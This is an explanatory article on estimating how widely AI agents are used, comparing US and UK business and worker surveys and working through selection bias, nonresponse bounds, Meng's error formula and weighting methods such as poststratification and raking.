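# Measuring the Uptake of AI Agents from Self-Selected Samples

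## What counts as uptake of AI agents, and why published figures differ

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, to carry out a multi-step task without a person directing each step. For example, someone who tells a system to gather their receipts, fill in a tax form and file it is using an agent, while someone who asks a chatbot to explain a tax rule is using AI but not an agent. Uptake is the share of a stated population that uses a technology at a stated threshold, such as having ever used it, using it weekly or using it in production. Forecasting how fast agents will spread requires an estimate of current uptake, but published estimates differ widely.

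*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve Board, compares three US surveys from the end of 2025. In the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which the US Census Bureau runs every two weeks among employer businesses, about 18% of firms used AI. In the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), a national online survey, about 41% of workers used generative AI in their jobs. The RPS dates back to 2020 and has asked about generative AI since August 2024, according to *What Work Does Generative AI Do* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026). Executives who answered the Survey of Business Uncertainty, a monthly poll by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, reported AI adoption at firms that employed 78% of the labour force.

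The three surveys count different things, so their figures would differ somewhat even if their samples were perfect. Only the rest of the difference can be evidence of flaws in the samples.

### Figures for AI and figures for agents

None of the three rates measures the use of agents specifically, so at best they set an upper limit on agent uptake. The Census Bureau's original question listed "virtual agents" as an example of AI, along with machine learning and voice recognition, so a respondent who answered yes could have been using any of them. The RPS researchers define generative AI as AI that creates text, images, audio or video "in response to prompts", which fits a chatbot better than an agent. The Atlanta Fed offered executives seven categories, which included robotics and autonomous vehicles but not agents.

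Some questions that do name agents have produced much lower numbers. In March 2026 the polling company Ipsos (2026) interviewed 2,021 US adults for the research group Epoch AI. Of the 1,032 who had used an AI service in the past week, 9% had ever used a system that "autonomously completed tasks". That is between 4 and 5% of all adults, a slight undercount because people who had not used AI that week were not asked the question. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, a telephone survey of 3,500 firms for the UK's technology ministry in early 2025, found that 16% of firms used AI and 7% of those used agentic AI, or about 1% of all firms.

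Other polls report higher figures. AI Magazine (2026) cited a worldwide survey by the consultancy EY, in which 16% of respondents had in the previous six months used AI that acts without human intervention. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reported a survey in which about two in ten organisations were "scaling" coding agents. These four figures are not directly comparable, because two describe people and two describe organisations, and in each case the respondent decides what counts as autonomous. A person whose e-mail program sorts messages automatically might answer yes, while a programmer whose assistant writes and repairs code for an hour might think of it as a code editor and answer no.

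### From trying a tool to handing over the work

The lowest threshold in use for uptake is having tried a tool once. A rate based on this threshold rarely falls, because someone who tried an agent in spring and gave up still counts in autumn. Ipsos (2026) gave such people a separate answer option in a July 2026 survey of US workers. For each task, respondents could answer that they had tried AI and stopped, that AI did some of the task, or that it now did most or all of it.

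Uptake figures vary considerably with the frequency of use they measure. In Allen's tabulation of the November 2025 RPS, 40.7% of workers used generative AI for their job at all, 35.2% had used it at least once in the previous week, and 12% had used it daily. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), about half of US adults use chatbots and 24% use them every day. Even weekly use can be light. Among past-week users in the March Ipsos poll, 62% had done no more than one or two quick tasks on their heaviest day. When the pollsters asked Gemini users how they had reached it, 47% selected an AI summary at the top of ordinary Google results. Researchers must choose whether to count reading such a summary as "using AI", and their choice changes the headline rate.

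Companies usually describe their use of AI as pilot, production or scaling. A pilot is a trial with a limited group of staff or customers, a system in production does part of the firm's ordinary work, and scaling means extending it across the organisation. No standard defines the boundaries between these stages, but uptake figures can differ widely between them. In the survey that IDM reported, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function, but only 44% said it was scaling AI across the enterprise.

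The threshold that matters most for autonomous deployment is work handed over without review, and it has the least evidence. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) comes closest to measuring it. Of 1,106 employed adults, 20% said that AI now handled at least one task that a coworker or contractor used to do. Among workers who design software or computer systems, 10% had given AI most or all of that task, and for the other nine tasks in the survey the share was below 7%. Workers used 66% of AI outputs with minor edits at most, and 6% with no changes. The 6% is not a rate of unsupervised work, because a worker may check a report line by line and find nothing to correct.

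### Populations, samples and weights

A rate should be reported with its population, the whole group it describes, because the choice of population can change the figure. The BTOS covers nonfarm businesses with employees. The UK's statistics office, ONS (2026), leaves out businesses with fewer than ten employees and counts a business as a user if it reports using at least one AI technology. The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption* (2026) gives the latest rate in that series as 35%. The gap between this and the American rate of about 20% in the same spring may reflect differences in population and survey question as well as country.

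A sampling frame is the list from which researchers draw a sample, such as a register of firms or a file of postal addresses. In a probability sample, they draw at random from the frame, so they know each person's chance of being invited. Ipsos recruits the panel for its Epoch AI polls this way, using addresses, as Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) explains. An opt-in sample consists of people who volunteered or came through an advertisement, and nobody knows how likely each person was to end up in it. OECD's *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (2026) covers over 2,000 small and medium-sized firms in 12 countries, some of them experimenting with agents, and describes its sample as non-representative.

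Even when a survey draws its sample at random, many of those invited may not answer. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about one in ten businesses responded to the latest BTOS supplement on AI. A low response rate biases the result only if willingness to answer is related to what the survey measures. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 invited people use agents. If 5% of users and 5% of non-users reply, the sample holds 10 users and 40 non-users, which gives the correct rate of 20%. If users find the subject more interesting and 10% of them reply, the sample holds 20 users and 40 non-users, which gives a rate of 33%. This error is called nonresponse bias. It is a form of selection bias, which arises when being in the sample is related to the thing measured. Opt-in samples are also open to selection bias, because people choose whether to join them.

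The usual remedy is to weight respondents so that the sample matches the population on known traits. The weighted rate is the sum of the users' weights divided by the sum of everyone's weights. Suppose graduates make up 40% of a population but 70% of a sample, and 50% of the graduates in the sample use AI, compared with 20% of the other respondents. The raw rate is 41%. Giving each graduate a weight of 40/70 and everyone else a weight of 60/30 lowers it to 32%. This is correct if the respondents in each group use AI at the same rate as the whole group. But if only 35% of all graduates use AI, and those who do were more likely to reply, the true rate is 26%. The weighted rate is then 6 points too high, because weighting by education doesn't correct for which graduates replied.

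### One economy, three correct rates

Differences in definition would remain even if nobody were missing from the sample. Suppose an economy has 100 firms, and every firm and worker answers truthfully. Of the 95 small firms, 15% have adopted AI, and of the 5 large firms, 60% have.

| | Firms | Workers per firm | Adopting firms | Workers at adopting firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 95 | 10 | 14.25 | 142.5 |
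| Large | 5 | 400 | 3 | 1,200 |
| Total | 100 | – | 17.25 | 1,342.5 |

The firm-weighted rate, which counts each firm once, is 17.25 out of 100, or 17%. The employment-weighted rate, which counts each firm by its number of employees, is 1,342.5 out of 2,950, or 46%. If half the workers at adopting firms use AI themselves, the worker rate is 23%. A journalist could report any of these as the share of the economy that uses AI. The three rates differ because they measure different things, not because of sampling bias, so better sampling would not bring them together.

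The same mechanism shows up in real data. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of US firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. Both figures come from the same survey question.

If people used AI only at firms that had adopted it, the worker rate could not exceed the employment-weighted firm rate. This holds in the invented economy but not in the real figures, where the RPS puts the worker rate at 41% and the firm rate is 32%. A second measure from Bonney and colleagues helps a little to explain the gap. Workers use AI in their tasks at 23% of firms, or 41% by employment, and sometimes they do so where the firm itself reports no use. But that 41% would match the RPS only if practically every employee of those firms used AI. Coverage may account for some of the excess, since the BTOS excludes public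 employees, for example. The rest must come from what respondents know and choose to report, or from who responded.

### The new wording of November 2025

From September 2023, the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it changed that wording to "in any of its business functions". Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, says the old question could miss uses such as writing marketing material, organising accounts or tax information, and brainstorming new products. By his figures, the share of businesses reporting AI use rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025 under the old wording, and was 17.3% under the new wording.

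Changing a few words therefore raised the measured rate by more than the preceding twenty months of growth. An analyst can't correct the older figures by multiplying them by a constant, because the jump varied by industry. Allen found that it ranged from 47% in professional services (10.6 percentage points) to 159% in manufacturing (7.5 points), which makes sense if manufacturers use AI mostly for office work and consultancies use it directly in the services they sell. Growth has been modest since then. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the rate moved between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026.

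Surveys of workers find more AI use in the United States than in Europe, while surveys of firms had found the reverse. In the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), Alexander Bick and four co-authors argue that the reversal comes mostly from differences in question wording. The European survey lists eight AI technologies and asks whether firms use them for any purpose. About 21% of EU firms that use AI use it in production processes, compared with 35% in marketing and sales. Across European countries, the any-purpose rate is on average five times the production rate. In early 2025, about 7% of US firms used AI in production, compared with an EU average of about 4%. Applying the European relationship between the two rates to the US figure predicts an American any-purpose rate of 34%, roughly level with the Netherlands.

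When the new question tested this prediction, the measured rate was 17%, half of what the European pattern implied. The paper notes that the October 2025 production rate of 10% would have implied 45.4%, an even larger shortfall. The broader question multiplied the US rate by about 1.7, compared with five in Europe. Leaving out firms with fewer than ten employees changes little, so the paper suggests that the format may explain the difference, because a respondent who reads a list of eight technologies may recognise one that a single general question did not bring to mind. Two BTOS supplements with more detailed lists support this explanation, since they found higher rates. Still, the paper's conclusion that the disconnect between American firms and workers was "mostly illusory" goes further than the test allows. The wording clearly explains some of the gap, but the explanation for the larger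 part is plausible and unproven.

### What the Federal Reserve comparisons blame

Federal Reserve Board staff have tried to explain such differences in general in two notes. In *Measuring AI Uptake in the Workplace*, Crane, Green and Soto (2025) reviewed existing surveys and found rates from 5 to about 40% among firms and from 20 to 40% among workers. They concluded that measurement explains part of the spread, but they put more weight on the fact that every series that ran over time showed rapid growth. Allen's note extends the comparison through 2025 and explains the causes in more detail.

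He considers the unit of analysis and the mix of firms in each sample the most important causes of the difference. Firms with 250 or more employees are 0.9% of US firms and employ 56.2% of the workforce. They supply 2.2% of BTOS responses but 27.4% of responses to the Atlanta Fed's survey, and they adopt AI more often than small firms. If these were the main causes, weighting by employment should bring the two surveys' estimates close together.

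| Firms using AI, around the end of 2025 | Each firm counts once | Each firm counts by its employees |
|---|---|---|
| BTOS | 18% | 32% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | 69% | 78% |

The two employment-weighted rates differ by about 46 points, though they cover roughly the same months. The right-hand column is the fair comparison because the 69% describes the Atlanta Fed's own sample, which has disproportionately many large firms. Other weights for firm size would not narrow the gap much, because the U.S. Census Bureau found only 37% using AI even among firms with at least 250 employees, and an average over size classes cannot exceed the highest class's rate. The Atlanta Fed's longer list of technologies, which includes robots and vehicles, does not fully explain the gap either, because executives put the rate for language models alone at 54%, well above the BTOS rate for AI of every kind.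 On these numbers, Allen's leading cause explains the smaller part of the difference between the surveys.

That leaves more of the difference to be explained by Allen's other causes. One is how the question is framed and how substantial a use has to be before people mention it. The Census Bureau originally designed its question to capture significant use, and Allen suspects that businesses may still read it that way after the rewording. Another is how much respondents know. About 10 to 11% of BTOS respondents say they do not know whether their firm uses AI, and employees sometimes use tools without telling the IT department. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) finds signs of both problems in European data for 2024. In some combinations of country and industry, firms report much more AI use than workers do, probably because the AI runs in back-end systems that workers never see. In a smaller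 number, workers report more than firms, which is consistent with informal use that management does not know about. Allen doubts that hidden use still explains much in the United States, given how much AI use executives themselves report.

The last cause on his list is social desirability, the wish to give an answer that looks good. He thinks the direction of this bias has probably changed. Soon after chatbots appeared, staff had reason to keep quiet about using tools that worried the security department. Now senior leaders may feel pressure to show that they have an AI programme, which would raise the figures in polls that rely on their answers. He offers this as a possibility and calls for more research. For practical purposes, he recommends the BTOS for the share of businesses, the RPS for the share of workers, and the Atlanta Fed's survey as an upper bound on how many people have access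 to AI at work.

Of these causes, weighting can adjust only the mix of firms or workers in the sample. For example, it can convert a firm-weighted rate into an employment-weighted one, or restore small firms to their proper share. It doesn't correct the answers themselves, such as when respondents forget a tool that wasn't mentioned in the question or executives exaggerate.

Allen's list does not include the possibility that firms and workers interested in AI are more willing to answer questions about it. Weighting by size and industry would remove the resulting error only if adopters and non-adopters of the same size and industry were equally willing to reply. The responses alone cannot show whether this is true, because they contain no information about AI use at firms that did not reply.

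## The case for random samples and official surveys

Survey statisticians have long dealt with self-selection by drawing samples at random. A random draw gives AI enthusiasts the same chance of an invitation as everyone else, even if the survey doesn't measure enthusiasm. They also argue that a large sample cannot make up for a badly selected one. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, compares sampling to tasting soup and notes that one spoonful is enough if the soup is well stirred, however large the pot.

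### Why a larger sample does not remove the bias

Meng, a statistician at Harvard, supports the argument with a formula for the exact error of a sample average. Take a population of N people. Let G be 1 for a person who uses agents and 0 for anyone else, and let R be 1 for a person whose answer ends up in the sample and 0 for anyone else. True uptake is the mean of G over the population. Uptake in the sample is the number of people with both G = 1 and R = 1, divided by the number with R = 1, which equals the mean of R × G divided by the mean of R. Subtracting true uptake from sample uptake gives

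error = [mean(R × G) − mean(R) × mean(G)] / mean(R)

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of R and G, which equals their correlation, ρ, multiplied by their two standard deviations. If n people answer, the mean of R is n/N and its standard deviation is √(n/N × (1 − n/N)). Substituting these and simplifying leaves

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of G. The error therefore depends on how strongly answering is related to agent use, how small a part of the population answered, and how much people differ in their use. Since the formula is only algebra, it holds for any kind of sample, as long as the answers are true.

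Suppose 5% of 160 million workers use agents and 5,000 workers answer a poll. Then σ is √(0.05 × 0.95), or 0.218, and the middle term is √31,999, or 179. In a simple random sample, ρ is zero on average and typically differs from zero by about 1/√N, which is 0.00008 here and produces an error of about 0.3 percentage points. But if agent users are more willing to answer and ρ is 0.005, the error is 0.005 × 179 × 0.218, or 19.5 points, and the poll would put uptake at 24.5% instead of 5%.

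The value of 0.005 comes from Meng's study of the 2016 US presidential election. He estimated a correlation of about -0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and saying so in a large survey, which meant the survey understated Trump's vote. With a correlation of that size, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would be only as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

However, in a sample of only 5,000 out of 160 million workers, a correlation of 0.005 requires agent users to be about six times as likely as other workers to end up in the sample. Even if every respondent used agents, the correlation would be only 0.024. The election figure is therefore a rather severe assumption for a poll of workers, so weaker selection is worth considering too. The last column of the table gives the effective sample size, which is the size of a simple random sample that would give an equally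 accurate estimate.

| How likely users are to be in the sample, relative to non-users | ρ | Reported uptake when the truth is 5% | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.0012 | 9.5% | 23 |
| 3 times | 0.0022 | 13.6% | 6 |
| 6.2 times | 0.005 | 24.5% | 1 |

Even in the mildest case, the reported rate is nearly double the true one. Collecting more answers in the same way does not correct this error, but it makes the wrong rate look more certain. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." If users are twice as likely as non-users to be in the sample, a poll of 500,000 workers still reports about 9.5%, but its margin of error shrinks from 0.8 points to 0.08.

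Pollsters cannot calculate ρ from their own data alone, because R equals 1 for everyone in the sample. They can calculate it only when someone has counted the whole population by other means, as happens after an election.

### Three vaccine surveys and an official count

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys of COVID-19 vaccination with the number of first doses reported by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Delphi-Facebook recruited people through the Facebook news feed, the Census Bureau ran the Household Pulse survey by text message and e-mail, and Axios-Ipsos was a poll by Ipsos for the news site Axios. By mid-May 2021 all three overestimated uptake, and the one with the fewest respondents came closest to the CDC's figure.

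The fourth and fifth columns of the table below are rough calculations that apply the result to AI. They assume that the true vaccination rate at the time was 60% and that all of the error came from who answered. The fourth column shows how much more likely vaccinated people must have been to end up in each survey. The fifth shows how the same degree of selection would change an estimate for a technology that 5% of people use.

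| Survey | Answers | Error, mid-May 2021 | Relative chance of being in the sample | Estimate when the truth is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points | 2.2 times | 10.5% |
| Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 points | 1.9 times | 9.1% |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points | 1.2 times | 5.9% |

When a technology is rare, the same selection bias causes a smaller error in percentage points but a larger error relative to the true share of users. A forecaster who starts from the Facebook-style estimate would think agents had twice as many users as they did.

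Bradley and colleagues calculated that in April 2021 the Facebook survey's effective sample size was below 10, although its margin of error was too small to see on their chart. The Axios-Ipsos poll's 95% confidence intervals were much wider and contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves. The CDC's counts also had errors, mainly from late reports, so the team repeated its calculations assuming the counts were off by 5% or 10%.

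The two large surveys, like the Ipsos one, chose at random whom to invite, so the comparison is not simply between random samples and volunteers. Facebook drew from its active users, and the Census Bureau from households for which it had a mobile number or e-mail address, about 81% of those on its address list. The respondents were still not a random sample of the population, because the lists left some people out and most of those invited did not answer. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse invited about a million people per wave, and roughly 7 or 8% responded. Ipsos recruited its panel by post from a list of addresses, gave tablets and internet access to members who had none, and got answers from about half of the members it invited to each wave.

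Differences in weighting explain only a small part of the result, and how the surveys recruited people mattered more. The Household Pulse weighted by education and race, but its estimate was still far too high. When the researchers reweighted one Axios-Ipsos wave from March using only age and gender, as Facebook did, the poll overestimated vaccination by 2 points, while Facebook's estimate for that period was 11 points too high.

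Small surveys can also be wrong. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small and medium-sized online surveys, and two of them missed the CDC's figure. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 surveys with official vaccination rates for people aged 18 to 59 and found a median error of 9.8 points. Of the 29 surveys that differed significantly from the official rate, 24 were too high. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* repeated the American comparison in India and found that the Facebook survey was off by an average of 37 points and a much smaller designed survey by 14. Even an error of 14 points would be too large for a useful estimate of agent uptake.

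Opt-in samples can get the trend wrong as well as the level, though some analysts trust them for the trend. Both large vaccine surveys also overestimated how fast vaccination was rising. Bradley and colleagues point out that this can happen even if nobody's willingness to answer changes. For example, suppose agent users are always twice as likely as non-users to be in the sample, and true uptake grows from 5% to 20%. The survey would show growth from 9.5% to 33%, or 24 points instead of 15, but that is a 3.5-fold increase instead of a fourfold one. A forecast that extrapolates points per year would therefore overestimate growth, while one that extrapolates a doubling time could underestimate it.

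### What these surveys measure about AI

The BTOS is the main official source on AI in American businesses. The Census Bureau selects about 1.2 million businesses, divides them into six panels and sends the survey to one panel every two weeks, so each business reports once every 12 weeks for a year. Each panel has about 200,000 businesses, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2025). Between November 2025 and February 2026, the survey included a longer supplement on AI, which about 117,000 businesses answered.

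The supplement suggests that most firms with AI use it narrowly. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57% of them used it in three or fewer business functions, and the most common function was sales and marketing. Two-thirds used it only to help employees with tasks. Just 2% of firms said AI had reduced their employment.

Overall use has since grown, reaching 24.6% of all businesses in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to Census data compiled by the healthcare consultancy Kent Applied in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026). In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the programmer Willison (2026) calculated that use among firms with at least 250 employees averaged 40.7% over the six most recent surveys as of late October.

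None of these figures is about agents. The full questionnaire, in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025), includes them only as "virtual agents" in its examples of AI. The list of technologies for the first supplement, in 2023–24, included "virtual agents or chat bots" as a single option (*Proposed Supplement Questions*), which would not have separated agents from chatbots. The bureau replaced that question for the second supplement, as it explained in its *Non-Substantive Change Request* (2025).

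The closest question in the current questionnaire asks whether the business used AI to "perform a task previously done by an employee". If 18% of firms used AI and 66% of those used it only to assist employees, then at most 34% of AI users, or about 6% of all firms, could have answered yes. This figure does not measure agent use, because a firm might have given an employee's task to a chatbot or a program that sorts invoices. A firm might also use agents for tasks that no employee did before.

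In September 2026 the Census Bureau proposed to repeat the supplement and move a question on generative AI into the regular survey. The changes described in Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026) include two questions on how AI affects employment but none on agents, so the next version may still not measure the use of agents.

Polls of randomly sampled individuals also mostly measure AI use in general. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 16% of US employees used AI daily in their role in August 2026, 32% used it at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year. Gallup recruits its panel by random sampling and weights for nonresponse. NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, also runs a random panel. Its *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that 61% of men and 49% of women used AI at work at least occasionally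 in November 2025. These rates are similar to Gallup's 53%, though nine months older.

Pew recruits its panel by mailing invitations to a random sample of addresses from a postal file that covers 90 to 98% of the population, and it interviews some members by telephone. When it asked people in February 2026 to name the first kind of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots and fewer than 0.5% named AI agents (Pew Research Center, 2026). This suggests that many respondents would have to guess what a question about "agents" meant, though it doesn't measure use.

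### The one estimate for agents

Ipsos runs its polls for Epoch AI on the same panel as the Axios-Ipsos vaccine survey, so the record of that survey is directly relevant. In the March 2026 poll, 9% of people who had used AI in the past week said they had ever used an agent, by ticking that option in a list of ways of interacting with AI.

Half of all adults had used AI in the past week, according to Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026), so the 9% comes to 4.5% of adults. Epoch AI reports sampling error as 90% Wilson intervals, a standard method that works well for small percentages. The same formula gives a range of about 3.8% to 5.3% here.

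The true uncertainty is wider, partly because Ipsos asked only adults who had used AI that week whether they had tried agents. If the other adults had tried agents as often, the rate for all adults would be 9%. That is very unlikely, because they use AI less, so the true figure is probably much closer to 4.5%. The sample may also overrepresent agent users. If it does so as much as the Axios-Ipsos poll overrepresented vaccinated people, the 4.5% would fall to about 3.8%.

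Careless answers matter more because so few adults report using agents. If 1% of adults ticked the box by mistake, they would make up more than a fifth of the apparent agent users. Random sampling does not prevent this, because the error is in the answers. Epoch AI included a fictitious AI service in its October list, and Ipsos removed anyone who claimed to use it. This catches some careless respondents, but not those who mistake an ordinary chatbot for an agent.

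In the July poll, 20% of employed adults said AI had taken over a task from a coworker or contractor, with a 90% interval of about 18 to 22%. The figure combines ten tasks, the most common of which was analysing data (7.1%), so a longer list would probably have produced a higher total.

Four months of growth and the difference in population explain some of the gap between 4.5% of adults in March and 20% of workers in July. More importantly, workers can delegate a task to AI without using an agent. A manager who once asked a human assistant to summarise reports and now pastes them into a chatbot counts towards the 20%, but still directs every step. The July figure therefore measures how far AI has taken over work from people, not how much of that work it does autonomously.

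October's poll of 2,015 adults was the first wave of a monthly tracker that will repeat the same core questions. Epoch AI's description mentions questions about days of use and who pays for AI at work, but none about agents. Unless a later wave repeats the March question, the tracker will not show how quickly agent uptake is growing. Even then, comparing the results with March's would need care, because the October wave changed several other questions.

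### When most of the sample stays silent

A random draw determines who gets an invitation, but the people invited still choose whether to answer. About 10% of businesses answered the BTOS supplement. Pew Research Center reported a cumulative response rate of 3% for its February survey, and Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) gives the same rate for June. That rate accounts for everyone who declined or dropped out at any stage, including recruitment to the panel. Among the panel members Pew invited, 87% responded in February and 86% in June, but these people had already agreed to join the panel and stayed in it. The methodology statement for the March Ipsos poll gives a margin of error of 2.2 points but no response rate.

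The economist Charles Manski developed a way to calculate how much nonresponse could matter without assuming anything about the people who didn't answer. If the response rate is r and a share p of respondents say yes, the lowest possible rate is r × p, which assumes that everyone who didn't respond would have said no. The highest is r × p + (1 − r), which assumes they would all have said yes. In the BTOS supplement, 10% responded and 18% of those used AI, so the true rate could be anywhere from 1.8% to 91.8%.

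In the BTOS, 10 to 11% of businesses answer "do not know", which adds a smaller uncertainty. The published rate in effect counts them as not using AI. If they used it as often as those that answered yes or no, the 18% would become about 20%. If they all used it, the rate would be nearly 29%.

Defenders of random samples reply that worst-case bounds are wide because they ignore all other evidence. Uptake reaches the upper bound only if every business that did not respond uses AI, including the smallest shops and building firms. A less extreme assumption about these businesses narrows the range considerably.

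| Assumed AI use among silent businesses | Possible rate for all businesses |
|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 100% | 1.8% to 91.8% |
| Between half and twice the rate among those that answered | 10% to 34% |
| Within a fifth below and a quarter above that rate | 15% to 22% |

The reply is fair, but it implies that when most of the people sampled don't respond, the estimate depends on an assumption about them that random selection can't provide. An opt-in poll similarly depends on an assumption about people who never volunteered.

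The Household Pulse is especially relevant to the BTOS because the same agency ran it and the response rates were similar. The agency chose whom to invite at random, yet the survey's vaccination estimate was 14 percentage points too high. If businesses that use AI were overrepresented in the BTOS to the same degree, a reported 18% would mean a true rate of about 10%. If they were underrepresented to that degree, perhaps because their managers are busier, the true rate would be about 29%.

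The BTOS should have less selection. Most of its regular questions are about revenue, staff, prices and so on, so interest in AI should have little influence on who responds. This argument is weaker for the supplement, because it is voluntary and businesses are told on its opening page that it "includes questions about this business's use of AI".

Random samples keep a clear advantage in checking such assumptions. The Census Bureau knows which businesses it invited, so it can compare those that answered with those that did not, using size, industry and other records it already holds. It similarly uses administrative data to study nonresponse in its annual income survey, and has acknowledged that nonresponse biased that survey's estimates of income and poverty (U.S. Census Bureau, 2025). The organizers of an opt-in poll cannot make this comparison because they have no list of the people who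 saw the invitation and ignored it.

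## The case for correcting opt-in samples by weighting and modelling

Some statisticians conclude from the same low response rates that pollsters should rely less on the random draw and more on the adjustment that follows it. Andrew Gelman of Columbia University and David Rothschild of Microsoft Research made this case in a 2014 post on the political science site Good Authority. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, had criticised the New York Times for using polls by YouGov, which matches volunteers from an online panel to the population. Gelman and Rothschild, who disclosed that they worked with YouGov, replied that random-sample pollsters make many assumptions too. A telephone poll gives everyone an equal chance only if everyone has a phone and is equally likely to answer it and agree to an interview, and when fewer than 10% respond,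 the pollster has to model the rest.

After AAPOR complained that opt-in methods have "little grounding in theory", Gelman asked in *buggy whip update* (2014) whether a random sample with 90% nonresponse had any either. Rothschild, in the workshop talk *Online, Opt-in Surveys*, rejected the division between random and opt-in surveys and placed them all on a continuum from the perfect random sample to the extremely biased opt-in one. In *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, Enns and Marshall (2026) write that readers can no longer judge a survey's accuracy by whether its sample was randomly selected. They work for Verasight, a firm that conducts both kinds of survey.

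Random and opt-in samples both depend on assumptions, but not necessarily equally strong ones. Random invitations reach some people who care about neither surveys nor AI, and a few of them answer, whereas people who never join an online panel can't appear in it. Both kinds of sample need modelling, but it has more to correct in an opt-in sample. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* found that the average error was about twice as large in opt-in samples as in random ones.

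The practical advantage of opt-in samples is their low cost. For *Online, Opt-in Surveys*, Goel, Obeng and Rothschild posted 49 questions in July 2014 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. They had 1,000 respondents in just over two and a half hours, at about 3 cents per question per person. The General Social Survey, which interviews a random sample of Americans in person, cost about $3 per question per person.

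Larger samples help researchers measure rare behaviour. Suppose 5% of workers use agents, and a researcher wants to know how many of those users let an agent act without review. A sample of 1,000 workers contains about 50 users, so if half of them say yes, the margin of error is 14 points. A sample of 20,000 contains about 1,000 users, and the margin falls to 3 points. At the prices above, asking 20,000 people one question costs $600 on Mechanical Turk and $60,000 in the General Social Survey. The extra precision is useful only if the agent users who volunteer for the survey behave like those who don't.

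### Poststratification

Poststratification is the simplest correction. The researcher divides the population into cells, estimates the rate of use in each cell from the sample, and averages the cells by their size in the population. If N_j is the number of people in cell j and y_j is the estimated rate there, then

estimate = Σ(N_j × y_j) / ΣN_j

Suppose 1,000 people answer an opt-in poll about agents. Technology workers are 10% of the population but 70% of the respondents. Of the 700 technology workers, 280 (40%) use agents, as do 30 (10%) of the other 300 respondents. The raw rate is 310 out of 1,000, or 31%. Weighting each group by its share of the population gives a poststratified rate of 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 10%, or 13%.

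The correction removed 18 points of error caused by the surplus of technology workers. The corrected estimate of 13% is right if, within each cell, people who use agents are as likely to answer the poll as people who don't.

Now suppose that users are k times as likely as non-users to answer, in both cells. The odds of use among respondents are then k times the true odds. If q is the rate among a cell's respondents, solving for the true rate gives

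true rate = q / (q + k × (1 − q))

With k = 3, the true rate is 0.4/(0.4 + 1.8), or 18.2%, among technology workers and 0.1/(0.1 + 2.7), or 3.6%, among everyone else. Averaging these by population share gives an overall rate of 5%. The poststratified estimate of 13% is more than two and a half times the true rate.

| How likely users are to answer, relative to non-users in the same cell | Technology workers | Others | True rate for the population |
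|---|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 57% | 18% | 22% |
| Equally likely | 40% | 10% | 13% |
| 1.5 times | 31% | 6.9% | 9.3% |
| 2 times | 25% | 5.3% | 7.2% |
| 3 times | 18% | 3.6% | 5.0% |

The same 1,000 answers are consistent with every row, so choosing a row requires information from outside the poll. *Modern Polling* explains more generally that the standard tools fail when a sample differs from the population in traits that are hard to measure, including "the concept being measured".

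Modellers answer that finer cells make the assumption more plausible. Technology workers who volunteer may differ from other technology workers, but perhaps software engineers aged 25 to 34 at large firms who volunteer are much like other engineers of that description. However, as Goel and colleagues note, finer cells also contain fewer respondents, so the estimated rate in each becomes unstable. The other methods are largely ways to deal with this problem.

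### Raking and propensity weights

Poststratification requires a count for every combination of traits. Raking requires only the total for each trait separately. The researcher looks for a weight w_i for each respondent such that, for every trait j,

Σ(w_i × x_ij) / Σw_i = c_j

where x_ij is 1 if respondent i has the trait and 0 otherwise, and c_j is the trait's share of the population. A computer first scales the weights until the sample matches the population on sex, say, then scales them again to match on age. The second step upsets the match on sex slightly, so the program goes round again until all the totals fit at once. W. Edwards Deming and Frederick Stephan published the procedure in 1940.

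Raking can match every total and still get the combinations wrong. Suppose half of all workers are under 40 and half have desk jobs, with a quarter of workers in each of the four combinations. In an opt-in sample, 40% are young desk workers, 40% are older workers without desk jobs, and the other two combinations make up 10% each. Half of this sample is under 40 and half has desk jobs, so both totals already match and raking changes nothing. If 60% of young desk workers use agents and 10% of everyone else does, the raked estimate is 30%, while the true rate is 22.5%. Poststratifying on the four combinations would give the correct rate. Researchers can reduce the problem by raking to some combinations as well as to single traits.

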